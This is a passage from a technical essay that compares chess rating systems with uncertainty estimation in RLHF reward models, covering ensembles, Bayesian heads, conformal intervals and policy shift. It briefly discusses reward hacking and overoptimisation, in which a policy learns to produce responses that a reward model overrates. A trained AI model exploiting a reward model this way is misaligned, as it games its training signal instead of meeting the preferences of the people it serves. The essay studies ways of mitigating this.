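which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. Model 2's scores of 5 and 4 would cost $81\eta$, whereas 0.5 and −0.5 make the same prediction and cost nothing. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and describes it as a crucial step that people often overlook. A direct alternative is to subtract each model's average score over the candidate responses to a prompt before measuring the spread. (Reward models trained on labels for single texts, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, have a real zero point and don't need centring.)

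Once the offsets are removed, a small spread means the members agree, but they may agree on a mistake. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding members moves the policy toward responses that their biased average scores highly. If all the members learned from the same annotators that long answers win, there's no reason to expect their scores for a long, wrong answer to differ.

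A Bayesian linear head can have a version of the offset problem. Suppose one feature equals 3 for every text. The feature cancels out of every $u_i$, so no comparison reduces the uncertainty about its weight. With $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation of every score therefore stays at 3 or more, however much data we collect. This doesn't affect the differences between scores.

### The uncertainty of a difference

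Since comparisons only provide evidence about differences, it makes sense to ask how uncertain the differences are. If two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ and correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}.$$

Two responses to the same prompt often share many features, so the errors in their scores are similar. Suppose a shared error accounts for 90% of the variance in each score, and the remaining 10% comes from an error independent of the other response's. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, their errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.9$, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2-1.8}\approx0.45$.

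Now suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0. The 95% interval for their difference runs from 0.3 to 2.1, even though their individual intervals, −0.76 to 3.16 and −1.96 to 1.96, overlap enough to make the responses look too close to call. The chance that the first response truly has the higher score is 99.6%. (An annotator would still choose it only about 76% of the time, because of outcome noise.) If we had wrongly treated the scores as independent, we would have put the chance that the first score is higher at 80%.

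For the Bayesian linear head, the calculation needs only one change. We replace the features of a single text with the difference between two texts' features:

$$\sqrt{(z_a-z_b)^\top H^{-1}(z_a-z_b)}.$$

Any feature that the two texts share drops out, including the one that equalled 3 everywhere.

The correlation can also be negative, and then separate error bars make us too confident about the difference between two scores. In the example with length and tone, the long, rude answer had a standard deviation of 1.41 and the short, polite one 0.71. If the scores were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 1.58, but the correct figure is 2.12. If annotators were really rewarding length, the long, rude answer is better than its score suggests and the short, polite one is worse. If they were rewarding politeness, the reverse is true. In both cases the errors have opposite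 signs, so they add up when we subtract one score from the other.

Published methods don't always use the correlation. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only when the two responses' intervals don't overlap. For two 95% intervals with standard deviations of 1, that requires a gap of 3.92. If the correlation is 0.9, a gap of 0.88 is enough for the 95% interval of the difference to exclude zero. The overlap rule in effect assumes a correlation of −1, which is the worst case.

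Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, test the difference between the two scores directly, by checking whether its confidence interval includes zero. They calculate the variance of the difference by adding the variances of the two scores, because they treat answers from two different language models as independent. This seems to be a mistake, because the relevant errors are in the reward model's weights, and the same weights score both answers. For answers that aren't independent, they suggest using $(\sigma_a+\sigma_b)^2$ instead. That variance is never too small, but it makes the test as overcautious as the overlap rule.

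Policy training often uses a slightly different comparison. Many current methods sample a group of responses to one prompt and subtract the group's average score from each. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, so what matters most is whether each difference has the right sign. Ono and colleagues show how to get the chance of a wrong sign from $H$. If $A$ is a response's score minus the group average, and $\bar z$ is the average of the group's features, then

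$$s=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top H^{-1}(z-\bar z)},\qquad P(\text{wrong sign})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|A|}{s}\right).$$

A response that scores 0.5 above its group's average, with $s=0.4$, has an 11% chance of really being below average. That chance is the same whether the standard deviation of its own score is 0.5 or 3.

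## How far can a reward model's uncertainty estimates be trusted?

A standard deviation is easy to attach to a reward model's score but hard to check. Glickman could test Glicko's intervals on simulated players because their true strengths were known, but nobody knows the true score of a real answer.

### What each method treats as uncertain

An ensemble's spread reflects only what differs between its members. The kind of ensemble that takes the least compute puts several small networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model. All the heads read the same features, so they can differ in how they use those features but not in the features themselves. Something must also keep the heads from becoming identical. If they were linear and a penalty pulled all their weights toward zero, training would bring them to the same weights, and the spread would be zero however few comparisons there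 were. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each head toward its own random starting point, which preserves disagreement where the comparisons provide little information.

A more compute-intensive ensemble uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices throughout a language model. Each member has its own matrices, so members can learn different features, though all start from the same pretrained model. The spread of their scores is still only an estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about 16% with 20 members and 27% with eight.

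Dropout makes an ensemble from a single network by randomly switching off some of its features and repeating the prediction many times. *RewardUQ* does this with a language model trained directly on the comparisons, where a response's score depends on how much more probable training made it. The problem is that the spread of the predictions needn't shrink as data accumulate. For example, if a linear last layer adds up 100 contributions of 0.1 to produce a score, a 10% dropout rate gives that score a standard deviation of 0.33, whether the weights were learned from a thousand comparisons or a million.

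A Bayesian linear head's uncertainty estimate narrows with more data, but it covers only the last layer's weights and leaves out any uncertainty about the features.

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response. The variance describes outcome noise, so it is closer to TrueSkill's $\beta$ than to a rating deviation, though it can differ from text to text. On an unfamiliar text, the predicted variance is as much of a guess as the mean. The two numbers are also hard to separate. If one response leads another by 2 and each score has a noise standard deviation of 2.2, the leader should win about 71% of comparisons. A lead of 0.9 with no noise in the scores gives the same 71%, so repeating the comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

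Quantile models also describe outcomes. They predict the rating that an annotator has a 10% chance of going below, the rating for a 20% chance, and so on. Developers can then apply conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to adjust the intervals between these quantiles until they cover the intended share of ratings.

### An early test of ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that an ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but the spread among its members' predictions was a poor measure of uncertainty. They made several copies of a pretrained language model, gave each a new random last layer, and trained each on its own random half of the data, which came from 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

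To test the spread of the ensemble's predictions, the researchers needed correct probabilities to compare them with, so they trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as correct. They then used this model to label a subset of the data, trained an ensemble on those labels, and checked whether its members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong.

The best rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36. If both quantities were roughly normal after rescaling, then for two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger ensembles and larger models did only modestly better than smaller ones.

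A reward model can be well calibrated and still have a poor spread. For example, a forecaster who gives every coin a 50% chance of heads can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which coins have been tested.

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that shared pretraining limits the diversity of reward models. The members of today's low-compute ensembles, which put many heads on one frozen network, share even more than Gleave and Irving's did.

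### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, compares four of these methods under the same conditions: 20 heads on a frozen model, eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and the Bayesian linear head.

The researchers built these on two families of language models. The Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general-purpose. The Skywork models, from 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods need more computing power, so the researchers ran those only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They tuned every method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons, then trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test was RewardBench,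 a set of comparisons covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, presumably because those two can change the features.

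That advice is useful for accuracy, but it makes the Bayesian linear head's error bars harder to interpret. The 26 million earlier preference pairs shaped the Skywork features, but the head's precision matrix includes only the comparisons in the new training set. Its standard deviation therefore leaves out any information from the earlier pairs about how to weight the features.

The ranking score combines accuracy with confidence. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, $c_t$ the share it gets right with confidence, and $c_f$ the share it gets wrong with confidence. (A prediction counts as confident when the two responses' intervals don't overlap.) The score is

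$$\frac{c_t}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{c_f}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

Take a model that gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and is confident about 400 of those and 40 of its 200 mistakes. Its error bars are informative, since its confident predictions are right 91% of the time. It scores

$$\frac{0.40}{0.84}-\frac{0.04}{0.36}=0.365.$$

If all the intervals are shrunk to zero, every prediction counts as confident and the score rises to $0.80/0.84-0.20/0.36=0.397$, so deleting useful error bars improves the model's ranking. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. With no error bars, a model that is right 70% of the time gets 0.24 and one that is right 90% of the time gets 0.62. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs, and they chose the 0.2 as a compromise between rewarding accuracy and rewarding well-placed confidence.

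They measured calibration in two ways. The first sorts predictions into bins and compares the average predicted probability in each bin with how often those predictions came true. If the model gives 70% on average and is right 65% of the time, the error in that bin is 0.05. The average error across bins was usually below 0.10.

The second measure does the same for the upper and lower ends of the intervals. It adds an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bound, so it never penalises an interval for being too wide, and an interval from 0% to 100% would score perfectly. These errors were usually below 0.04, but rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

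Intervals of zero width could also pass. Their error on the second measure is exactly half their error on the first, because the test counts every comparison in both directions. A model with no error bars and an ordinary calibration error of 0.02 would therefore meet the 0.01 limit the researchers used to choose settings. Neither measure shows whether a 95% interval contains the true score 95% of the time.

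The intervals had no stated coverage. The researchers set the half-widths by hand, at two standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and at half a standard deviation for the Bayesian linear head. Even if the Bayesian head's posterior were exactly right, its interval would contain the true score only 38% of the time.

Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their confident mistakes didn't fall as quickly as their confident correct answers rose. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, which the ranking score penalises. Most of the small models' predictions were close to 50%, and the few that weren't were slightly overconfident.

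The researchers deliberately did not train a policy in any of these experiments, so they could study the estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. RewardBench's responses are also fixed, whereas a policy's responses change during training.

### Uncertain features as well as weights

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model, which scores each response as a weighted sum of 1,024 factors, using the same weights for every response. Neither the factors nor the weights can be negative, and both have probability distributions. The distributions over a response's factors are meant to capture noise and ambiguity in people's preferences, and those over the shared weights capture epistemic uncertainty.

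The priors favour values near zero, so only a few factors should matter for any one response, and factors that mislead the model should end up with almost no weight. One factor responded strongly when the answer to a question about blowing up a balloon was "Sorry, but I can't assist with that".

Training maximises the fit to the comparisons minus $\eta$ times a penalty for how far the distributions stray from their priors. Duan and colleagues use $\eta=0.00001$. For the shared weights, this is near the 1/40,000 that Bayes' rule implies with 40,000 comparisons. For each response's own factors, Bayes' rule implies a value of 1, so the penalty is about 100,000 times too weak. Random variation in a score lowers the average log-likelihood, so shrinking the factors' spread improves the fit, and the penalty does very little to prevent it. Even if the model scores texts well, the spread it reports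 for one response may be a poor measure of the uncertainty in that response's score.

The method does score texts well. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training comparisons, it reached 74.2% accuracy on held-out data from the same source and 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.8% and 64.5% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% and 65.2% for an ensemble of three ordinary models. It also held up better when the researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 40% of the training comparisons. It added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

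The results on length are more mixed. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%. The model still scored the wrong answer higher nearly two times in three, which is worse than choosing at random.

Duan and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising against the scores. They generated up to 405 responses to a prompt, picked the one their reward model scored highest, and then scored that pick with a separate, larger reward model. With one of the two Gemma models, the ordinary reward model gave its own picks the highest scores, but the larger model scored those picks lowest and the new model's picks highest.

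They then trained two 8-billion-parameter language models as policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. The reported average gains are 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the averages printed for the starting models don't match the individual scores. Recalculating those averages gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two tests, of trivia and reading comprehension, account for nearly all of the 7.5. The trivia score rose from 33% to 72%, probably more because the model presented its answers differently than because it knew more. For the second policy, training with an ordinary reward model gave a slightly higher average, 62.8 against 62.3.

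People tended to prefer the first policy's answers to those of its starting model. Two experts judged 50 pairs of answers, and on average the first policy won 51% and lost 31%.

None of these experiments tests whether the uncertainty is the right size. Forcing most factors toward zero could improve accuracy even if the model's uncertainty estimates were useless. A fair test would check whether responses with wider distributions have larger errors, as Gleave and Irving did for their ensemble.

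### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage even if the network is wrong. It needs a calibration set of texts that were kept out of training and have known ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a quantile model. The paper's datasets give each response a numeric rating, such as a helpfulness score, so the method doesn't work directly on ordinary comparisons.

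Suppose the model divides the possible ratings of a text into 20 ranges of different widths, each of which should have a 5% chance of containing the actual rating. For each calibration text, we start with the narrowest range. If it doesn't contain the rating the text received, we try the narrowest run of two neighbouring ranges, then three, and so on until the run contains that rating. A text with a predictable rating might need three ranges, and one with a surprising rating might need 19.

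With 99 calibration texts and a target of 90%, we sort the 99 counts from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If the 90th count is 19, the interval for every new text is its narrowest run of 19 ranges. An accurate model would have needed about 18, so the extra range corrects for the model's overconfidence.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new text comes from the same source as the other 99, its count is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the interval contains its rating. Ties can only raise this chance. The argument works even for a bad network, although the intervals will then be wide.

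The 90% coverage is an average over texts, so 99% on easy prompts and 81% on hard ones would satisfy it if the two were equally common. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual text, but this stronger result requires the predicted quantiles to converge on the true ones, which is close to assuming that the network is right.

These intervals also cover the rating that an individual annotator gives, so they include outcome noise. If people's ratings of an answer are spread evenly between 2 and 4, a 90% interval must span most of that range even after a million ratings. A rating deviation would have shrunk almost to zero by then, so the interval's width is not a rating deviation.

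Pan and colleagues ranked test responses by estimated uncertainty and measured the prediction error on the more certain half. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.611 for a model without uncertainty estimates on a random half. The best competing uncertainty estimate got 0.396, so the advantage over it was small. The advantage was larger on a safety dataset, where the error was 0.013 against 0.042.

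This test shows that the intervals help identify reliable scores. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contained the actual ratings, which is what the theorem is about. Their abstract mentions less reward hacking and better-aligned policies, but they ran experiments only on the reward model and left broader tests of policy training to later work.

### When the policy moves

The rank argument fails when the new texts differ from the calibration texts, and training a policy is meant to change the texts it produces. In the first section's example, half of the 100 equally good responses were familiar, with score errors of 0.1, and half were unusual, with errors of 1.0. Fixed-width 90% intervals calibrated on the familiar responses would extend 0.16 on either side of the score and contain the true score for only 13% of the unusual responses. A quantile model could do better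 by widening its intervals for unusual texts, but the calibration texts would not show whether it had widened them enough.

Selecting the highest-scoring response makes its interval unreliable even without unusual texts, as happened with the top-rated of 20 equal players. If the errors for the 50 familiar responses are independent and each response has a correct 90% interval, the interval for the highest-scoring one will contain its true score only 8% of the time, and a policy chooses among far more than 50 responses.

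More data from the old policy may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to a change in the texts being scored, combined with a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. Such a model can only approximate those preferences, and the best approximation for the old policy's responses is generally not the best one for the new policy's. With unlimited comparisons of old responses, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty could fall to zero while the scores of new responses stayed wrong, as in Tang and colleagues' five-player example.

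One remedy is to reweight the calibration texts. If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to produce a certain response, that response counts ten times. Developers can calculate these weights exactly because language models give a probability for every response. But reweighting can leave very little usable data. Suppose a type of response made up 1% of the old policy's output and makes up half of the new policy's. A calibration set of 1,000 texts would have about ten of that type, each with a weight of 50, and the whole set would be only as informative as about 40 equally weighted texts. Real weights can be much more extreme, since a 200-word response becomes 17,000 times more probable if each word becomes just 5% more probable. Reweighting also can't account for types of response that never appeared in the calibration set.

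The reweighting also assumes that nobody used the intervals to choose the policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that using them this way "nullifies coverage guarantees". The policy then depends on the calibration data, and the choice favours policies whose risks the data happen to understate. Any training method that rewards a policy for staying inside the intervals has this problem.

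Prinster and colleagues restore a guarantee by limiting the policy instead. They start from a policy known to be safe, cap how much more probable the new policy may make any response, and use the calibration data to decide how high the cap can go. They guarantee that the average rate of failures, such as false claims, stays below a level the user chooses. This does not ensure that the reward model's score for a particular response is right.

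A chess federation is in a better position, because an overrated player has to keep playing. Suppose someone of true strength 1500 has a rating of 2000 and a rating deviation of 50, and plays 20 games against opponents correctly rated 2000. The rating predicts ten points, but the player will probably score about one. If the rating were right and there were no draws, the chance of winning at most one game would be about one in 50,000. Because the rating deviation is too small, Glicko lowers the rating only to about 1908 after these games, but further losses will keep lowering it.

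During policy training, a reward model might overrate 20,000 responses with the same fault, with no equivalent of a lost game to expose the error. The model's scores are not results, so they can't show that its error bars were too narrow. Pan and colleagues suggest recalibrating the intervals as the policy changes, but that would require people to rate the new responses.

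## What should be assumed about a newcomer?

Suppose an unrated chess player enters a first tournament and beats all five opponents, each rated 1800. Leaving draws aside, the probability of this result is 62% for a player of strength 2200, 95% for 2600 and 99.5% for 3000. The probability keeps rising with the player's strength, so the maximum-likelihood rating is infinite. In its rules, the World Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) calls the rating difference for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and prints 800 points in the table as a stand-in.

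Perfect records are common among players with few games. Someone whose true strength is 2000 has about a one in four chance of winning all five games. Texts that appear in only one comparison have the same problem. The results alone can't give such newcomers a sensible score, so a rating system has to assume something about them in advance.

### Provisional ratings

Until February 2024, FIDE used a rule of thumb for newcomers who scored more than half. Under the regulations FIDE (2021) approved, they started at their opponents' average rating plus 20 points for each half point above 50%. Five wins out of five is five half points above, so our player would have started at 1900. Newcomers who scored less than half got the full difference from the conversion table. A score of four out of five therefore put a newcomer 60 rating points above the opponents' average, while one out of five put them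 240 below it.

The American federation uses another method, which Glickman and Doan (2025) describe in *The US Chess Rating system*. For players with eight games or fewer, it replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that reaches an expected score of 1 at a lead of 400 points. Any rating of 2200 or more then predicts five wins over our five opponents. The calculation works upward from a low starting value and stops at the first rating that fits, 2200, so five more wins against 1800-rated players would not change the result.

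This formula also has a ceiling of 2700. Glickman's *Ratings Committee Report* (2026) says the committee considered raising it to 2800 and decided not to. One player's rating had briefly jumped to an implausible level after a freak result and then fallen sharply.

Both federations also give newcomers a larger K-factor, so that a bad first rating doesn't last. FIDE's is 40 until a player has completed 30 games, then 20, and 10 once the player has reached 2400. The usual US formula is

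$$K=\frac{800}{N'+m},$$

where $m$ is the number of games in the current event and $N'$ is the "effective" number played before it. This is very close to Glicko, whose effective K-factor after the same number of even games would be $695/(N'+m)$, leaving out its prior. US Chess is in effect storing a rating deviation in the form of a game count. FIDE's 40 corresponds to an RD of about 83, which a Glicko newcomer reaches after 17 even games, so it is too small for the first few games.

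### Two imaginary draws

Since March 2024, FIDE has added two imaginary games to every newcomer's results, both of them draws against opponents rated 1800. Our player now has six points from seven games, a score of 0.857. FIDE's table rounds this to 0.86 and converts it to 309 points, which gives a first rating of 2109. (An earlier draft, FIDE's *Table of changes Rating Regulations*, added the same two draws but kept the 20-point steps, and would still have given 1900.)

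A Bradley-Terry fit with the same two draws gives almost the same answer. At the best-fitting rating, the expected total equals the actual total, so $7p=6$. The odds are then 6 to 1, and the rating is

$$1800+400\log_{10}6=2111.$$

The two-point gap comes from the rounding and from FIDE's table, which follows a bell curve instead of the logistic.

These pseudo-games are equivalent to a prior on the newcomer's rating. A draw counts as half a win and half a loss, so two draws multiply the likelihood by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the newcomer's chance of beating an 1800-rated player. As a function of the newcomer's rating, $p(1-p)$ is exactly the density of a logistic distribution centred on 1800, with a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt3$ natural units, or 315 chess points. That is nearly as large as Glicko's starting RD of 350.

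The same belief is simpler on the scale of probabilities, where every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This assumption about the untossed coin gave a forecast of 11/12 after ten heads. After five wins, it gives a forecast of 6/7.

In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) describe a general version with a "dummy item" of average quality, which every real item beats and loses to equally often. The number of pseudo-games affects ratings a lot when there are few real games. The ECF, England's chess federation, adds a single fictional draw when it calculates a performance rating. With one draw against an 1800-rated opponent instead of two, our player's Bradley-Terry rating would be 2217.

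The effect fades as games accumulate. A player who scores 80% in five games against 1800-rated opponents has a maximum-likelihood rating 241 points above theirs, and the two draws reduce that gap to 159. After fifty games at 80%, the two draws reduce it only to 229.

FIDE's rule uses this prior to choose a rating and then discards the uncertainty. After five wins, the belief that starts from the two draws still has a standard deviation of about 235 points. FIDE then uses a K-factor of 40 for the player's next games, which would be appropriate if the standard deviation were 83 points.

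### Why 1800?

More than a decade earlier, Jeff Sonas, the consultant who proposed the change, had suggested two draws against opponents rated 1600. FIDE's officials rejected the idea, partly because the number seemed arbitrary. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) gives the evidence for the idea. Between 2010 and 2013, players with a first rating from 1100 to 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, while players who started above 2000 tended to lose points. Improvement could explain the gains but not the losses. Both make sense if first ratings included a lot of luck and nothing pulled them back toward the middle.

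In those years the errors roughly cancelled out. Later, far more newcomers entered near the bottom, with ratings that were too low. Elo moves points from one player to another, so these newcomers took points from their opponents, who became underrated and took points from others. By 2023, players rated 200 points above their opponents were scoring 68% instead of the expected 76%. Among players rated from 1000 to 2000, Sonas found that real differences in strength were only about 60% as large as the differences in rating. FIDE responded with a one-time increase to all ratings below 2000, along with the two draws.

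Sonas picked 1800 by simulating what the ratings would have been under different values. He acknowledges that it may seem high, but says a slightly high number helps counteract the fall in ratings. So 1800 is partly a guess about a newcomer and partly a correction for a fault elsewhere in the system, and someone who copied the number into another system would copy that correction too.

Early results were disappointing because they didn't suggest that newcomers were entering with higher ratings. In *FIDE rating changes*, the blogger vladchess (2024) found that the 28,529 players who joined the list between March and October 2024 had an average rating of 1571. Players who joined during a similar period in 2023 had averaged 1331, or 1599 after applying the one-time increase. The comparison is rough because it covers only seven months and two different groups of people.

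A system that tracks uncertainty limits this kind of damage. Suppose newcomers to an Xbox game are weaker than the regulars, but TrueSkill starts them at 25 anyway. When a newcomer loses to a regular rated 25 with a $\sigma$ of 1, the regular gains only 0.08 points. A steady stream of overrated newcomers would still slowly push up the regulars' ratings.

### How broad should the first belief be?

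A starting RD can be expressed as $(347/\mathrm{RD})^2$ even games against opponents of known strength. Glicko's 350 is worth about one game. The ICCF starts unrated correspondence players at 1800 with an RD of 250, which is worth about two. TrueSkill's starting $\sigma$ of 25/3 is worth slightly less than one. TrueSkill's scale is arbitrary, so the size of this $\sigma$ matters only relative to $\beta$. It is twice $\beta$, so a newcomer who turns out to be one $\sigma$ above average would beat an average player 92% of the time.

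Here is how our player would fare under the different rules, if we know the opponents' strengths exactly:

| Rule | Starting belief | Rating after five wins |
|---|---|---:|
| Maximum likelihood | none | infinite |
| FIDE until February 2024 | none | 1900 |
| FIDE since March 2024 | 1800 ± 315 | 2109 |
| US Chess, adult with no other rating | 1300, with no weight | 2200 |
| Glicko, all games in one period | 1500 ± 350 | 2331 |
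| Exact posterior mean from Glicko's prior | 1500 ± 350 | 2125 |

Glicko's 2331 is an artefact of its single-step update. A player rated 1500 is very unlikely to win five games against opponents rated 1800, so the slope at 1500 is steep and one step along it overshoots. If the games fall in five separate rating periods, Glicko recalculates the slope after each game and gives 2113.

The right width depends on how much players differ, which past results can show. The simplest method is to run the system on old games with several starting RDs and keep the one that predicts best. The defaults of *glicko*, a function in the R package PlayerRatings, were tuned in roughly this way on chess data.

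Varin and Firth (2024) have a faster method in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*. They put the same penalty on players' strengths that the Bayesian linear head puts on its weights, so each strength has a normal prior with variance $1/\lambda$. To find $\lambda$, they look at pairs of games that share a player. If everyone is equally strong, a player's two results will match (both wins or both losses) half the time. If strengths vary enormously, they will match two-thirds of the time, since a player who ranks between the two opponents will beat one and lose to the other. The observed share of matches therefore shows how spread out the players are. With $\tau$ as the share that match minus the share that don't,

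$$\lambda=\frac{1-2\sin(\pi\tau/2)}{\sin(\pi\tau/2)}.$$

If 60% of the pairs match, $\tau=0.2$ and $\lambda=1.24$, so strengths have a standard deviation of 0.90 on a scale where outcome noise in a game has a standard deviation of 1. A player whose strength is 0.90 above average beats an average player 82% of the time.

They tested this in simulated tournaments. With 20 players and little training data, plain maximum likelihood predicted worse than a forecast that ignored who was playing. The penalised fit predicted best in every setting and did well even when the true strengths had more extreme values than a normal distribution typically produces.

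A penalty can also fail because of how items are paired. Hamilton and Tawn simulated 100 items, such as school essays, each with 20 comparisons. With random pairings, all four penalties they tried greatly reduced the bias in the scores. When they paired items with similar records, as many chess tournaments do, only one still worked. The penalty commonly used for grading essays depends on an item's win rate. An excellent essay compared only with other excellent essays wins about half the time, so this penalty barely changes its score, however exaggerated that score is.

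### What background information is worth

We often know something about a newcomer. In rapid and blitz chess, FIDE (2024) uses a new player's standard chess rating, if they have one, as their starting rating. *TrueSkill 2* uses players' experience and their skill in other game modes, though its other additions also contributed to its better predictions in Halo 5.

Background information should change both the estimate of a newcomer's strength and the uncertainty around it. Suppose strengths in two game modes both have a standard deviation of 350 points and a correlation of $\rho$. A player 400 points above average in the first mode should start $400\rho$ above average in the second, with an RD of $350\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. That is 320 points above average with an RD of 210 if $\rho=0.8$, or 200 points with an RD of 303 if $\rho=0.5$. The player should start the full 400 points above average only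 if the two modes test the same skill.

The ICCF lets an outside rating replace the default starting rating of 1800, but it keeps the RD at 250 either way. US Chess treats a newcomer's other ratings as equivalent to some number of games. In Glickman and Doan's example, a player joining the online blitz list has ratings of 1759, 1643 and 1658 in three over-the-board formats. After a discount for age, these count as 5.98, 2.74 and 4.15 games, and their weighted average is 1702. US Chess caps the total at ten games, which corresponds to an RD of about 110.

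A newcomer with no other rating gets a starting value based on age, 50 points per year up to 1300 at age 26. This value counts as zero games, so a ten-year-old who beat our five opponents would get a first rating of 2200, the same as the adult.

### A newcomer to a reward model

A reward model's weights can grow without limit, just as an unbeaten player's rating can. With 4,096 features and 1,000 comparisons, there will usually be weights that predict every comparison correctly, and doubling them always lowers the loss. A weight penalty stops this growth. In the earlier example with length and tone, suppose the long, polite answer had won all 100 comparisons instead of 60. The model would give it a 98% chance of winning the next one with $\lambda=1$, and a 99.96% chance with $\lambda=0.01$. We can't tell from the data which value of $\lambda$ is better, because both models predict every result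 correctly.

The penalty is only part of the prior. Another part comes from the features learned in pretraining, which determine which texts the model treats as alike. Pretraining is therefore like a newcomer's record in other game modes. *RewardUQ* found that accuracy depended heavily on the choice of starting model, which is consistent with this. If the model has learned from many comparisons that annotators dislike evasive answers, and its features also detect evasion on a new subject, it can reasonably give an evasive answer there a low score with a small error bar.

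But the Bayesian linear head leaves out something that every chess system includes. A player's background never fully determines the player's strength, so even with $\rho=0.8$ the newcomer keeps an RD of 210. The head assumes that features determine a text's score completely, which amounts to setting $\rho=1$. To restore the missing part, we could give every text a deviation of its own, with standard deviation $\tau_0$, so that

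$$\sigma(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z+\tau_0^2}.$$

The long, polite answer in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.20. With $\tau_0=0.5$, the standard deviation would be 0.54, and no number of comparisons between other texts could bring it below 0.5.

Ordinary preference data can't reveal $\tau_0$. When each text appears only once, a text that is better than its features suggest looks the same as an annotator with unusual taste. Using the same text in several comparisons would help, by the same logic as Varin and Firth's matching results, because a text that keeps doing better than the model predicts probably has some quality that the features miss. Different annotators would need to make the comparisons, since one person's mistaken impression could produce the same pattern.

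A linear head can also be overconfident about texts more extreme than any in the data. Suppose a policy learns to write answers with features of (10, 10), ten times as long and as polite as any that annotators compared. In the original example, where the long, polite answer won 60 of 100 comparisons, such an answer gets a score of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard deviation has grown only in proportion to the score, so the model still gives a 98% probability that this answer is better than a short, neutral one, even though annotators may well hate it. FIDE avoids such extrapolation by capping first ratings at 2200.

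A developer can test a reward model's prior by treating whole categories of text as newcomers. They could leave every poem out of training, or every answer above a certain length, and then check whether the model's errors on those texts are as large as its standard deviations imply. One would tune Glicko's starting RD the same way, by checking the forecasts for players' first games. Holding out random comparisons is a weaker test because the held-out texts resemble the training data.

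### A new model on a leaderboard

A language model that joins a leaderboard is much more like a chess player than a response is. It keeps its identity from one comparison to the next, so its rating can improve with its own results. Game priors therefore work almost unchanged. TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* describes a modified TrueSkill, with the usual high starting $\sigma$, for a site where language models compete in text games. (Whether to display a cautious figure for new models is a separate decision.)

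A model's background can also help set its starting rating. Suppose a developer's new models have usually landed about 40 points above their predecessors, give or take 30. The next one could then start 40 points above its predecessor with an RD of 30. That prior carries as much information as 134 comparisons with evenly matched models, which helps a lot in the first few days. On a leaderboard as busy as Chatbot Arena, it would eventually make almost no difference.

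A prior with a rating deviation (RD) of only 30 could at first hide how much better a new model is. Suppose the model wins its first 20 comparisons, all against models that match its starting rating. A model no better than its opponents would do this about once in a million tries. The best-fitting rating is only 45 points above the starting value with an RD of 30, but about 550 points above it with Glicko's RD of 350.

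## Which comparison should be collected next?

Chess federations mostly rate whatever games people play, but a developer training a reward model can choose which two responses an annotator compares. Every label costs money, so it makes sense to choose comparisons that give the model new information.

### Players as a network

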